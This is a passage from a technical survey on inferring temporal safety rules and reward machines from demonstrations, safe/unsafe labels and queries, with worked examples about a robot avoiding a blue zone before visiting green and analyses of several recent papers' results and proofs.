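Their main test reuses the five demonstrations from the 2017 study in which a robot that has been in water must dry off before it recharges. With no safety property and cautious merging, the learner found both the goal and the drying rule in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier method. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the drying tile, because the robot did so in every demonstration that used the tile. Watanabe and colleagues say that more samples would remove this rule if nobody intended it.

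With aggressive merging the drying rule vanished, and the automaton let a wet robot charge. It still had no transition for lava, which no demonstration had touched. Adding the safety property restored the drying rule in both versions of the method, but the automata differed:

| | Property imposed after merging | Property enforced during merging |
|---|---|---|
| States in the learned automaton | 13 | 5 |
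| Average error in trace probabilities | 1.65 × 10⁻³ | 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ |

Enforcing the property during merging cut the error by a factor of about 22. In a larger comparison with growing numbers of samples, the version that did this was again more accurate and produced smaller automata, and neither version allowed a violation. The 2021 paper describes this version as faster than the other, but the later article describes it as slower.

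These results show how well the method learns preferences under a known rule. They provide little evidence about whether it can learn the rule, since the property already contained the ban on lava and a version of the drying requirement. In the larger comparison, the researchers also drew the demonstrations at random from the true automaton, so every allowed trace had some chance of appearing. An expert heading to a charger produces much less varied demonstrations.

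*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, from the group behind the one-class decision trees, presents a method that is not given a property. The method first finds sub-goals by clustering the situations that demonstrations visit often, such as a block resting in a certain place. Each state of its automaton is the set of sub-goals completed so far, so two demonstrations that complete the same sub-goals in different orders reach the same state. From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the method found all six valid orders, those that place the lower block of each stack first. An exact solver-based method ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals, and Roy and colleagues' formula learner failed to find the right rule even on simple tasks.

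If the sub-goals in the running example are "reach green" and "reach blue", this method recovers the order, since no demonstration reached blue first. It can't learn a ban on a second green, because it records each sub-goal only once. It also treats any order outside the demonstrated paths as invalid, so it can't distinguish a habit from a prohibition. The method relies on an expert to read and correct the automaton.

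### Can people state the rules in advance?

The fourth view depends on someone writing the prohibition correctly. In one of Watanabe and colleagues' examples, a robot pours three liquors and must never pour the third before the other two. But their formula only forbids pouring either of the others on the step right after the third. A robot could therefore pour the third liquor first, wait one step and then pour the rest without breaking the formula. The learned automaton excluded that order only because the three demonstrations never showed it.

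The paper's language makes such mistakes more likely. Its safe formulas have only two temporal operators, "next" and "always", which cannot express "no blue before green" for runs of every length. A designer can forbid blue for the next ten steps unless green comes first, and the drying rule in the experiments counts ten steps the same way. The merging procedure needs only an automaton, so the designer could avoid the problem by supplying the three-state automaton directly.

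People without training in logic do much worse, according to the object-placement study by Cuellar and colleagues. The 35 participants, aged 18 to 34, first saw eight pictures of red, green and blue objects in a box, all of which followed the same 12 rules. Each participant then packed eight boxes, following whatever patterns they had noticed, and described those patterns in their own words. Finally, they learned a small formal language and wrote the patterns in it. The table gives the share of participants whose response contained each rule, with the rules grouped by kind.

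| Kind of rule (three of each) | Inferred from demonstrations | Written as formulas | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies north or east of another | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Each object sits in a corner formed by neighbours or walls | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
| Objects lie inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

The last row matters most for safety. Almost nobody wrote that the objects belong inside the box, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention, but most people's demonstrations showed it. The written descriptions were also imprecise. Among participants who wrote that objects "cluster" around a corner, some always placed them against the walls, while others only placed them nearby.

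For each participant, a program then packed one box using the rules inferred from their demonstrations and another using the formulas they had written. Participants agreed that the first box matched their patterns (p = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ against a neutral answer) and disagreed that the second did (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷).

This is the best evidence against asking people to write rules, but the rules in the study describe where objects lie in a finished arrangement, not the order of events. The participants were also trying to display patterns, whereas an expert heading for a door displays a rule only when it affects the route. The study compared demonstrating with writing and did not test whether people can recognise a violation, which methods based on feedback require.

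### Labelling runs as safe or unsafe

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, ask for one judgement per run. The learner starts with a template for the rule, such as "never go left of one line or right of another", a few runs that an expert has marked safe, and a few marked unsafe. The template leaves out the positions of the lines. The method then repeats four steps:

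1. A search finds the positions that minimise the average of two error rates, the share of safe runs that the rule rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts.
2. A policy trains to maximise reward under the resulting rule.
3. The expert labels a small batch of runs from the new policy, and these join the data.
4. The loop ends once the share of safe runs in the latest batch exceeds a chosen threshold.

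The number of answers therefore depends on how many rounds the learner needs. Yifru and Baheri report that the final policies perform nearly as well as policies trained with the true constraint. In their experiments, however, a program computed the labels from the true rule, so the results don't account for human error.

With this stopping rule, the loop corrects constraints that are too loose but not ones that are too strict. Suppose the true line lies at 1.0, the safe runs reach 0.7 and the unsafe ones reach 1.2. Any line between 0.7 and 1.2 fits the data. If the search picks 1.1, the policy will probably cross 1.0, the expert will label those runs unsafe, and the line will move. If it picks 0.8, the policy will stay below 0.8, the expert will label every run safe, and the loop will end with a constraint that is too strict. A mistaken ban on entering green twice would also survive, because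 the policy would never do so and the expert would have no such run to label safe.

The templates for the two navigation tasks, one with boundary lines and one with eight circular hazards, concern only the agent's current position. An earlier version of the work, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a genetic algorithm to search for the formula itself. That version defines a safe run as one that reaches the objective without breaking a constraint. A run that breaks no constraint but never reaches the objective would then count as unsafe, which could teach the learner a liveness requirement as well as the safety rule.

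Other methods do not use a formula. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers a cost of 0 or 1 for each state-action pair. The budget is known in advance, and an evaluator gives feedback on only a subset of the runs, because judging every run during training would be impractical. For the zone rule, this works only if the state records whether the agent has visited green.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) sets a stricter target, that the agent should never take an unsafe action, even while learning. The labels apply to single actions, and the agent can always fall back on a policy known to be safe. Learning is difficult because a yes-or-no label reveals little about neighbouring states. A numerical reading can show that danger is getting closer, but a "safe" label is the same one metre from the edge as one centimetre from it.

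### Asking about chosen traces

In all of these methods, the current policy determines which runs the person sees. Query-based learners instead choose the traces themselves, so they can include ones that neither an expert nor a cautious policy would produce. Most are based on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 and the survey *Model Learning* (2019) describes. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular trace is allowed. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or gives a trace on which it is wrong.

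The learner keeps a table with a row for each opening stretch of a trace it has considered and a column for each continuation. Two openings with identical rows appear to lead to the same state. For the zone rule, the learner first finds that n and g are allowed on their own and that b is forbidden, whatever follows it. Its first guess is "never enter blue". The teacher replies that gb is allowed. The empty trace and g had identical rows, but b is forbidden after the first and allowed after the second, so the learner adds b as a column. The new column separates "before green" from "after green", and the learner's second guess is the true automaton.

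This takes 21 membership queries and two equivalence queries. A learner that knows violations are permanent can answer six of the 21 itself. The remaining queries include whether gg and ggb are allowed, and a yes to either removes the ban on a second green that made the first two views fail. The demonstrations also help, since the first guess conflicts with one of them, ngb, and the learner could correct it without asking anyone.

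The equivalence query is the weak point because a person who could check an automaton against an unwritten rule could nearly have written the rule. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, call these queries often impractical and note that sampling and testing replace them in practice. If a wrong automaton misjudges 1% of sampled runs, it takes about 300 correctly labelled runs to have a 95% chance of catching a mistake, and many more if mistakes are rarer.

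Shah and colleagues also argue that people are relatively poor at answering membership queries and find it easier to say which of two runs they prefer. They assume that nobody prefers a forbidden run to an allowed one, so if the person prefers x to y, the learner can discard every rule that allows y but forbids x. At each step, the learner finds a membership query and a comparison that would each eliminate many candidate rules, and chooses between them based on how much effort each type takes the person.

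For the ban on a second green, a comparison between ggb and ngb helps only if the person prefers ggb or finds the two equally good. An honest preference for ngb fits both the true rule and the ban. Comparisons therefore give less information than membership queries. In the experiments, the robot already knew that it must avoid lava and recharge, and it had to learn the drying rule by asking. A variant of L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries beyond those that the known part of the task could answer. The new method could also ask for comparisons, and it needed fewer than 11 membership queries once each counted as four times the effort of a comparison. On average, each membership query it saved required about two extra comparisons, so the trade is worthwhile only if people find comparisons at least twice as easy.

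A program gave all the answers in these tests too. The method can detect some errors, such as a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it can then drop the conflicting answers or ask for a correction. It cannot detect a mistake that is consistent with the other answers, so if someone wrongly says that ggb is forbidden and never contradicts this, the learner will adopt the ban.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces membership queries with preference queries, which compare two traces. Its algorithm, REMAP, treats the unknown value of each trace as a variable and uses the comparisons to constrain those variables. REMAP is proven to stop with a correct automaton, but the proof relies on exact equivalence queries. When sampling replaces them, the algorithm is guaranteed only a small error with high probability.

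### Language models as rule writers

A language model could do the part that people find hardest, turning a description into a formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines compact language models with light symbolic reasoning to produce formulas of linear temporal logic. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that such translation needs clear and comprehensive text. That paper instead studies how to learn formulas from traces marked as allowed or forbidden. Existing tools for linear temporal logic can do this with thousands of traces and no language model.

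Few studies have measured how well language models propose temporal rules from behaviour. The *L*LM* experiments described under the second view are among them, but the model in those experiments only answered questions.

In the object-placement study, only 3% of participants mentioned in plain language that the objects belong inside the box, so even a perfect translation of their words would have left that rule out for nearly everyone. A model with good common sense might add the rule unprompted, but someone would still have to check each rule it added, either by reading a formula or by judging the runs that the rule forbids.

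## Can the true rule be recovered from behaviour?

More recordings of the same kind would not have determined the rule in the running example. Research on reward machines describes precisely what a learner could recover if it knew exactly how the expert would act in every situation.

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward each time it reads a label. The zone automaton becomes one if the move from "before green" to "violated" gives a reward of −10, say, and every other move gives 0. Even complete knowledge of the rewards does not determine the machine. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and gets a reward of 1 for eating it. Three different machines give exactly these rewards. The simplest gives the agent no useful memory. Another has three states,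 which is enough to guide the agent to press the button, look in one room and then try the other. The third has four states and also tracks whether there is a cookie and, once the agent has looked, which room it is in.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study a harder case, where the learner sees the labels and the expert's behaviour but not the rewards or the machine's states.

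### The expert's policy, indexed by history

The expert knows which state u its machine is in and chooses action a in environment state s with probability π(a | s, u). An observer doesn't know u, but does know the sequence of labels σ that led to it. The observer can therefore describe the expert's behaviour as a policy over histories:

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ(σ)),

where δ(σ) is the state the machine reaches after reading σ from the start. Shehab and colleagues call this the prefix tree policy. It amounts to a table with one row for each place and each label history that can lead there.

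On the trip to the door beyond the blue zone, an expert in the neutral cell next to blue usually turns aside to visit green if its history is n. If its history is ngn, it has already been to green and usually walks straight into blue. The same cell therefore has two rows with different action probabilities.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if this table is the same for their optimal policies there. Machines that give the same reward for every label sequence are always policy-equivalent, but machines that give different rewards can be too. Watching the expert in that environment cannot distinguish policy-equivalent machines, so the learner can at best find one that is policy-equivalent to the true machine. Shehab and colleagues look for one with as few states as possible.

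The expert in this work maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varied choices, like the entropy-seeking agent in the second view. This expert has a single optimal policy, which takes every available action at least occasionally. Every history the environment can produce therefore eventually appears, including those an efficient expert would never show.

### From different behaviour to different states

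If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, the learner can infer that those histories led to different states of the expert's machine, because the expert's choice depends only on the place and the machine's state. In the running example, n and ngn are two such histories. Identical actions do not show that the states are the same, since an expert may act the same way in different states.

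Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint in a satisfiability problem. The program represents the machine's transitions with the same kind of yes/no variables as Roy and colleagues' search, with one grid per label. It traces each history from the start state by multiplying the grids for its labels in order, and requires the two histories in a pair to end in different states.

The search begins with one state and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. A single pair such as n and ngn rules out the one-state machine, which corresponds to the rule that allows everything. Once the transitions are fixed, an existing inverse reinforcement learning method finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

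Shehab and colleagues sometimes require that if a label moves the machine into a state, repeating that label keeps it there. This suits tasks where the time spent in a region doesn't matter, and it lets the program shorten ngg to ng. On one task, it cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and solver time from 6.97 to 0.81 seconds. Like the merging of repeated colours in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, the requirement rules out a ban on a second step in green, but it also rules out any true limit on time spent in blue.

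### How long the histories must be

The table has infinitely many rows, because histories can be arbitrarily long. Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite part of it is enough. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max, a learner that knows the expert's policy for all histories up to length

|S| × u_max²

will find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. For a floor of 100 cells and a machine of at most three states, that length is 900 steps.

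The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learned machine satisfies every constraint from histories up to this length but fails on a longer pair. The expert acts differently in some place after the two histories, yet the learned machine puts both in the same state. When the true and learned machines both run along the first history, each step gives a triple made up of the agent's place and the state of each machine. There are at most |S| × u_max² such triples, so any longer history must repeat one.

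Removing everything between the two occurrences leaves a run that is still physically possible, because the agent was in the same place at both ends of the cut, and the run ends in the same triple as before. Repeating this shortens the history to the permitted length, and the second history can be shortened in the same way. The true machine still reaches the same two states, so the expert still acts differently after the two shortened histories, while the learned machine still puts both in one state. This is a contradiction, because the learner already had both shortened histories and its constraints required different states for them.

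The bound on the number of states is essential here, as it was for getting around Gold's theorem. The learner now also has a definite stopping point, because histories longer than the stated length cannot change its answer.

No computer could use that guarantee directly, because with three labels the number of sequences of length 900 has 430 digits. In practice, the learner can stop much earlier if all the machines that still fit are policy-equivalent, for instance because they differ only in how their states are numbered.

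### Four tasks, and one that stays ambiguous

In the experiments, Shehab and colleagues computed the expert's policy exactly and then listed every machine that fitted it.

| Task | Environment states | States in the true machine | Guaranteed length | Length used | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | The true one and its renumberings |
| The same patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | The true one and its renumberings |
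| Stack blocks into three arrangements in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | The true one and its renumberings |
| Stack blocks into two arrangements, avoiding another | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |

The same rule can require different evidence in different environments. In the original rooms, the shortest history that reaches the machine's last state is ABC. With the hallway (H) between the rooms, it is AHBHC.

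The last task is the closest to a safety rule. A robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles, taking the top block from one pile and placing it on another. It should reach arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through arrangement d. In the true machine, success leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Passing through d gives an immediate reward of 0.2, as a temptation, but leads to a state that gives 0 forever.

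The robot earns 1 per step after success and 0 per step after failure, whatever it does. No action is better than another in either state, so an entropy-seeking expert acts completely at random in both. The expert therefore behaves the same way after a run that goes from a through an intermediate arrangement to b as it does after a run that passes through d on the way, and no pair of histories requires the learner to treat success and failure as different states.

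When the solver was allowed four states, it found more than 1,000 machines consistent with this behaviour. Renumbering the three states other than the start gives at most six copies of any one machine, so at least 167 of these machines differ by more than their numbering. When it was allowed only three states, it found a single machine up to renumbering, which is smaller than the true one but consistent with everything the expert did.

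A three-state machine can still make a robot avoid d, because the rewards belong to transitions. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiments, a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 10. A machine that gave a reward of 10 once for reaching b after a, and 0.2 once for reaching d, would therefore create the same incentives even if both transitions led to the same final state. But with a shared final state, no state would mean "the rule has been broken", so a designer could not use the learned states to monitor the robot for violations.

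### When a safety rule leaves no mark on behaviour

Shehab and colleagues prove their results for rewards, not constraints. The discussion below extends their reasoning to safety automata, an inference that goes beyond their proofs.

If the entropy-seeking expert obeys a strict rule, it never takes a forbidden step but takes each permitted step from time to time. It therefore eventually produces every allowed trace that the floor makes possible, which is nearly what Gold's model requires. In some circumstances, part or all of the rule would still stay hidden.

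#### The forbidden traces cannot occur

Suppose a wall surrounds the blue zone and its only gap opens from the green zone. Nobody can then enter blue before green, so the true rule and the rule that allows everything are policy-equivalent on this floor. No number of recordings made there, from any expert with any goal, could distinguish them. The learner needs a floor with a second entrance to blue, where an expert who still goes through green shows that it is obeying a rule. Or it could ask a person whether the trace b is allowed, since a person can judge a trace that is impossible on the walled floor.

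Distance can have the same effect as a wall. If the agent always starts three or more steps from blue, it cannot break the rule "no blue on the first step", so no recording can show whether that rule applies. Recordings that start beside the blue zone could show this. Missing the rule does no harm while the walls and starting point stay the same, but it matters once either changes.

#### Breaking the rule would gain nothing

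As the third view showed, an expert that always takes the best route reveals nothing about a rule that doesn't reduce its reward. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an expert that sometimes takes poor routes. In the third view's example, such an expert chose among four routes to the door and took the one with two visits to green on 4.7% of trips. After about 63 trips, the learner has a 95% chance of having seen that route at least once, and so of ruling out a ban on a second visit to green.

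That figure depends heavily on how random the expert is. If the weight on varied behaviour were a quarter as large, the expert would choose that route on about one trip in 160,000. The theorem would still hold, because even a tiny difference counts when the policy is known exactly. But a learner with a few hundred recordings would almost certainly keep the ban.

Choosing informative tasks works better than waiting for rare mistakes. A task can expose an over-strict rule if obeying that rule would make the task much harder, so that the expert breaks it. To expose an over-permissive rule, the expert needs a task that would be easier if it broke the true rule, so that its refusal to do so is informative. Kim and colleagues rely on variety among tasks when they pool them, but a designer who knows which rival rules remain can pick tasks to separate them.

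| Rival rule | Task that separates it from the true rule | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | Reach a door straight across blue, with green off to one side | Goes round by green, although crossing directly is shorter |
| No blue in the first two steps | The same, starting far enough back that the direct route enters blue on the third step | Still goes round by green, although this rival would permit the direct route |
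| Nothing may follow a step in blue | Reach any door beyond blue | Crosses blue and carries on |
| No blue before green and no second green | Fetch two parcels from green, one at a time | Enters green twice |
| Green and blue alternate, green first | Cross a blue zone two steps wide | Takes two steps in blue in a row |

The last task also eliminates the rule in the first view that required a visit to green before every step in blue. The five tasks test only rival rules that someone has already thought of, so other rules could still be consistent with all five.

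#### Nothing the expert does afterwards differs

The expert's behaviour may show that a step is undesirable without showing that it permanently violates the rule. Suppose the zone rule is a single penalty of 10, applied the first time the agent enters blue before green. From the cell next to blue, the expert usually turns aside after history n and goes straight after ngn, so the learner must assign these histories to different states.

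Now suppose the expert has entered blue too early and returned to the same cell, giving the history nbn. It has already incurred the penalty, so it has no further reason to avoid blue and goes straight ahead, just as it does after ngn. The learner must therefore separate nbn from n but need not separate it from ngn. The smallest machine that fits has two states, with both g and b moving it from the first to the second, so it merges the states "violated" and "after green".

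The prohibition remains only as the penalty on the transition for b. A designer could restore the missing state by redirecting that transition to a new, permanent violation state, if the learner has recovered the rewards well enough to show which transition carries the penalty. Copying only the learned states and transitions, without the rewards, would lose the rule.

The expert would also rarely produce the history nbn. With a penalty of 10 and the four routes from before, it would cross blue directly on about one trip in 3,200. If the rule were absolute, it would never do so, and the learner would have no evidence about what follows a violation. The learner could not tell whether only the first early entry counts as an offence or each further entry does too.

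A recording of an expert accidentally breaking the rule can help only if the accident changes what the expert does next. In the second view, the wind blew the expert into water, and the expert's detour to a drying tile showed that being wet mattered. Under the zone rule, an expert blown into blue would continue to the door, so its behaviour would not reveal the violation. To mark it, the environment would have to end the run at that point, or a person would have to label the run unsafe.

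### What the theorem takes for granted

The learner in the theorem knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. A real learner has to estimate them from recordings, and its estimates for two histories that lead to the same state will almost never be equal. If the expert walked into blue on 17 of 20 occasions after one such history and on 19 of 20 after the other, a program that compared the numbers directly would add a state to explain the difference. The learner therefore needs a statistical test to decide whether the underlying probabilities differ. A test that is too sensitive would add states that the rule doesn't have, and one that is too lax would merge states that the rule keeps separate.

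In the journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) extend the results to a finite set of demonstrations from an optimal policy. Besides the grids and blocks, they apply the method to a robotic arm with continuous states and to data from experiments with mice.

The lemma also assumes that the expert's choices depend only on its place and the state of its machine. Human habits can break this assumption. Someone who tends to keep left after leaving the green zone acts differently after different histories, and the learner would have to add a state for the habit as if it were part of the rule. Time limits cause a similar problem. An expert with ten steps to finish may hurry near the end, and a machine that explained this would have to count the steps. The theorem avoids this by assuming that runs go on for ever.

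The labels must be correct too. If they miss even one visit to green, the expert appears to walk through blue after the wrong history. The constraints could then be impossible to satisfy with the true number of states, or the learned machine could have an extra state that accounts for the error.

A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the need for labels. It indexes the expert's policy by the sequence of places the expert has visited, and the solver chooses a label for every place along with the machine's transitions. The same bound on history length applies. In one test, a robot in a 16-cell warehouse had to repeatedly visit a pickup point and then a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone. From histories up to length 9, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one. It gave the danger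 cells their own label without being told which cells they were.

For a prohibition, this result is more encouraging than the one from the block-stacking task, probably because the warehouse task never ends. An expert that acts at random because it has succeeded looks the same as one that does so because it has failed, but a robot that is always on its way to the next pickup or drop-off never finishes its task and starts acting at random.

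The difficulty is the number of histories. On the patrol task with hidden labels, histories up to length 9 gave 414 million pairs, which took nearly 25 gigabytes to store. In the 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues therefore choose which histories to ask about:

1. The program solves the problem for short histories and keeps a sample of the machines that fit.
2. It looks for pairs of slightly longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same state and half send to different states.
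3. It asks how the expert would act after each history in the most evenly dividing pairs, up to 250 pairs at a time.
4. Whenever the expert's behaviour differs, it adds the pair as a constraint, which eliminates about half of the machines, and then moves on to longer histories.

If the expert behaves the same way after both histories, the program learns nothing from the pair, since identical behaviour does not prove identical states. Even so, on the patrol task the method needed only 292,000 pairs and about half the total computing time, 3,545 seconds against 7,186. With the larger of two sample sizes, it narrowed the candidates to the true machine by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates. In the warehouse, the researchers kept 10,000 of more than 150,000 initial candidates, and with the larger sample the method reached the true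 machine by length 12 in all 15 trials.

These queries require the learner to put the expert in any history and read off exact action probabilities, which is easy with a computed policy but hard with a person. Shehab and colleagues present the 2026 method as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution. They suggest estimating the policy from recordings, as the journal version does for known labels, but leave open how well the method would tolerate errors in that estimate when the labels are also unknown.

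## Does a learned rule keep its meaning in a new environment?

The walled-in blue zone showed that a rule learned on one floor may fail on another, and it may also fail on a different robot. An expert driving a heavy truck keeps much farther from a cliff edge than a cyclist does, so a learner that copies the truck's margin learns about the truck's brakes as well as the cliff. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised constraint learner always mixes the hazard with the robot's dynamics.

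### States that have failed and states that are bound to fail

Their example is a car driving through a forest. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The unavoidable-failure set, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube, contains every state from which no way of driving can guarantee that the car misses the trees in the worst wind. It includes the failure set and states such as being two metres from a trunk at full speed. The failure set depends only on where the trees are, while the unavoidable-failure set also depends on the dynamics, meaning how the brakes, steering and wind turn one state into the next.

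Suppose one expert must stay out of the failure set and another must stay out of the unavoidable-failure set, and both want the same reward. Qadri and colleagues prove that the two have the same best policies:

1. A policy that never hits a tree can never enter the unavoidable-failure set, because a crash would follow.
2. A policy that stays out of the unavoidable-failure set never hits a tree, because that set includes every crashed state.
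3. The two requirements therefore permit the same policies, so the best policies under one are also the best under the other.

Step 1 assumes worst-case wind. On a calm day, a car could enter the unavoidable-failure set and still avoid failure, so the equivalence doesn't hold for an expert who relies on calm weather. For an expert who doesn't, the two constraints are policy-equivalent, like the reward machines in Shehab and colleagues' work, so no number of recordings can show which set the expert had in mind.

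### Which set the learner returns

Both sets fit the data, but the learner has to return one. The main theorem concerns one perfectly executed round of the constraint game from the third view. The learner starts with no constraint and trains an entropy-seeking agent, which visits every state at least occasionally because nothing is forbidden. The expert has the same objective but obeys the true constraint, so it visits every state except those in the unavoidable-failure set.

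A classifier then learns to tell the agent's states from the expert's. Its best possible score for a state s is

log(ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ(s) is how often each of them visits s. Inside the unavoidable-failure set the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. The states with an infinite score, which the learner forbids, are exactly the unavoidable-failure set.

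The proof needs exact training, exact visit frequencies and a classifier that can represent any function of the state. It also needs an expert who visits every safe state, which Qadri and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee. Pooling many tasks relaxes this last requirement, because the experts only have to cover the safe states collectively. Some safe states may still be unreachable. For example, a car could safely park forever in a clearing ringed by trees, but no driver can reach it safely, so the learner would forbid the clearing as well as the trees.

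Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that has to get around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 by default, and wind pushes it at up to 0.6 along each of two axes. The driver can change the speed by up to 1.5 in either direction in the agile version, and by up to 0.7 in the sluggish version, which also has a lower turning limit. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal wind (about 0.85), while the sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1.

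For each car, they collected about 200 demonstrations from agents that knew where the obstacle was, with different starts and goals. They then ran five rounds of Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, with a small neural network as the constraint. For comparison, they used a standard solver to compute the unavoidable-failure set on a grid of eight million states.

The computed unavoidable-failure set was larger for the sluggish car, and each car's learned constraint had a similar shape to its computed set. This evidence is mostly visual. The researchers also plot accuracy scores averaged over three training runs, but according to the caption these are comparisons with the failure set, which is the wrong set for testing the theorem. They attribute the errors to states that no demonstration covered. For the agile car, the unavoidable-failure set is close to the obstacle. The researchers argue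 that earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint because it commonly used agile systems.

### Weak brakes and strong brakes

These results cover constraints on single states. Applying them to rules about history is an inference that goes beyond the proofs.

The failure set of the zone rule contains every product state whose automaton state is "violated". The unavoidable-failure set adds the "before green" product states from which the agent can no longer avoid entering blue before green. It contains no "after green" states, so a position and speed that make violation unavoidable before the agent visits green can be harmless afterwards. An idealised learner working on product states would forbid the whole unavoidable-failure set.

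Suppose two vehicles drive straight at the blue zone at 4 metres per second, have not visited green, and have no room to turn. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. One vehicle has weak brakes that decelerate it at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 metres to stop. The other has brakes four times as strong and needs 1 metre. The table shows what happens 3 metres from blue when one vehicle uses the constraint learned from the other.

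| Constraint learned from | Vehicle using it | Constraint at 3 metres | What the vehicle can do | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | Strong brakes | Forbids the pair | Stop with 2 metres to spare | Over-strict |
| Strong brakes | Weak brakes | Allows the pair | Enter blue at 2 metres per second, even under full braking | Over-permissive |

The over-strict constraint reduces the reward the vehicle can earn. If the route to green turns off 2 metres before blue, the vehicle with strong brakes could safely reach the turning at up to 5.7 metres per second, but the learned constraint limits it to 2.8.

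The harm from the over-permissive constraint depends on how the designer uses it. Quint and colleagues blocked actions by looking one step ahead. A filter of that kind would let the weakly braked vehicle continue at 4 metres per second until it was about 1 metre from blue, far too late to stop. A planner that looks ahead to the end of the run would find that the vehicle must start braking 4 metres out, as it would under the true rule, because the learned set still contains blue itself.

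Qadri and colleagues argue instead that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot would make a sluggish robot needlessly cautious. This does not seem to follow from their assumption that the sluggish robot's unavoidable-failure set contains the other robot's. A sluggish robot that can avoid failure does so by staying outside its own set. It therefore stays outside the smaller set too, and the borrowed constraint adds no restriction. Needless caution arises when the constraint forbids states that the new robot could recover from, as with the strong brakes above. They ran no experiment in which one car trained under the other's constraint.

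For future work, they propose learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two vehicles, this would leave the margin learned from the one with strong brakes, which is closer to the true rule but still wider than the rule requires.

### Rules over labels

The rule "no blue before green" does not depend on a robot's speed or braking. When a designer trains a new robot on product states, which pair the robot's state with the automaton's, the training has to discover the pairs from which that robot cannot avoid breaking the rule. Using the rule in another building only requires labelling its green and blue zones. This is the best argument for learning an automaton over labels instead of a cost over raw states, and Cho and colleagues' formulas produced fewer violations in changed environments than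 constraints without memory. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest that constraints might transfer better if they were learned over features chosen not to depend on the dynamics, provided that the new system can match the expert's behaviour on those features.

A rule learned from labels can still depend on the dynamics of the expert's robot. Suppose someone also labels a slippery ramp that leads down into the blue zone. The expert's robot cannot stop on the ramp, so the expert never enters it before visiting green. A learner that prefers tight rules would conclude that both ramp and blue are forbidden before green, which is too strict for a robot whose tracks grip the ramp.

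A learner that prefers short rules can make a more dangerous mistake. If the ramp is the only way into blue, "no ramp before green" is as short as the true rule and explains the expert's behaviour equally well. In a building where blue also has an ordinary door, an agent trained under that rule could use the door to enter blue before green. Planning further ahead would not help, because the learned rule does not restrict entry to blue itself.

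Rules that count steps have the same weakness. If the drying and charging tiles were farther apart in a new room, no robot that moves one tile per step could obey the one-step rule that Watanabe and colleagues' learner learned by accident.

### New tasks for the same robot

Changing only the task is a milder test, since the reward differs but the dynamics and the rule stay the same. Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a constraint learned from several tasks carries over to others.

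The geometric condition would identify the cost itself. A policy can be written as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and its average cost is those frequencies multiplied by the costs and added up. The policies that use up the cost budget exactly therefore lie on a flat surface, and enough points on the surface determine its direction, which gives the cost. The lemma requires:

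- as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, each optimal for its own task;
- experts whom the constraint holds back, so that each would earn more without it;
- experts who take every possible action in every reachable state at least occasionally;
- no expert whose frequencies are a mixture of the others'.

The zone rule on 100 cells has 300 product states and four actions, so this would take 1,200 experts. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions quite strong. The third requirement also excludes absolute prohibitions, because an expert who never enters blue too early never takes the forbidden step. It suits rules that allow occasional violations, such as one early entry in twenty runs.

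The lemma's claim that the cost is then unique up to scaling looks slightly too strong. An agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there, so a learner can move cost around without changing how policies compare, roughly by adding a point for entering a corridor and subtracting it on the way out. No recordings under the same dynamics could rule this out. The ambiguity is harmless for new tasks under those dynamics, but it can matter when the dynamics change.

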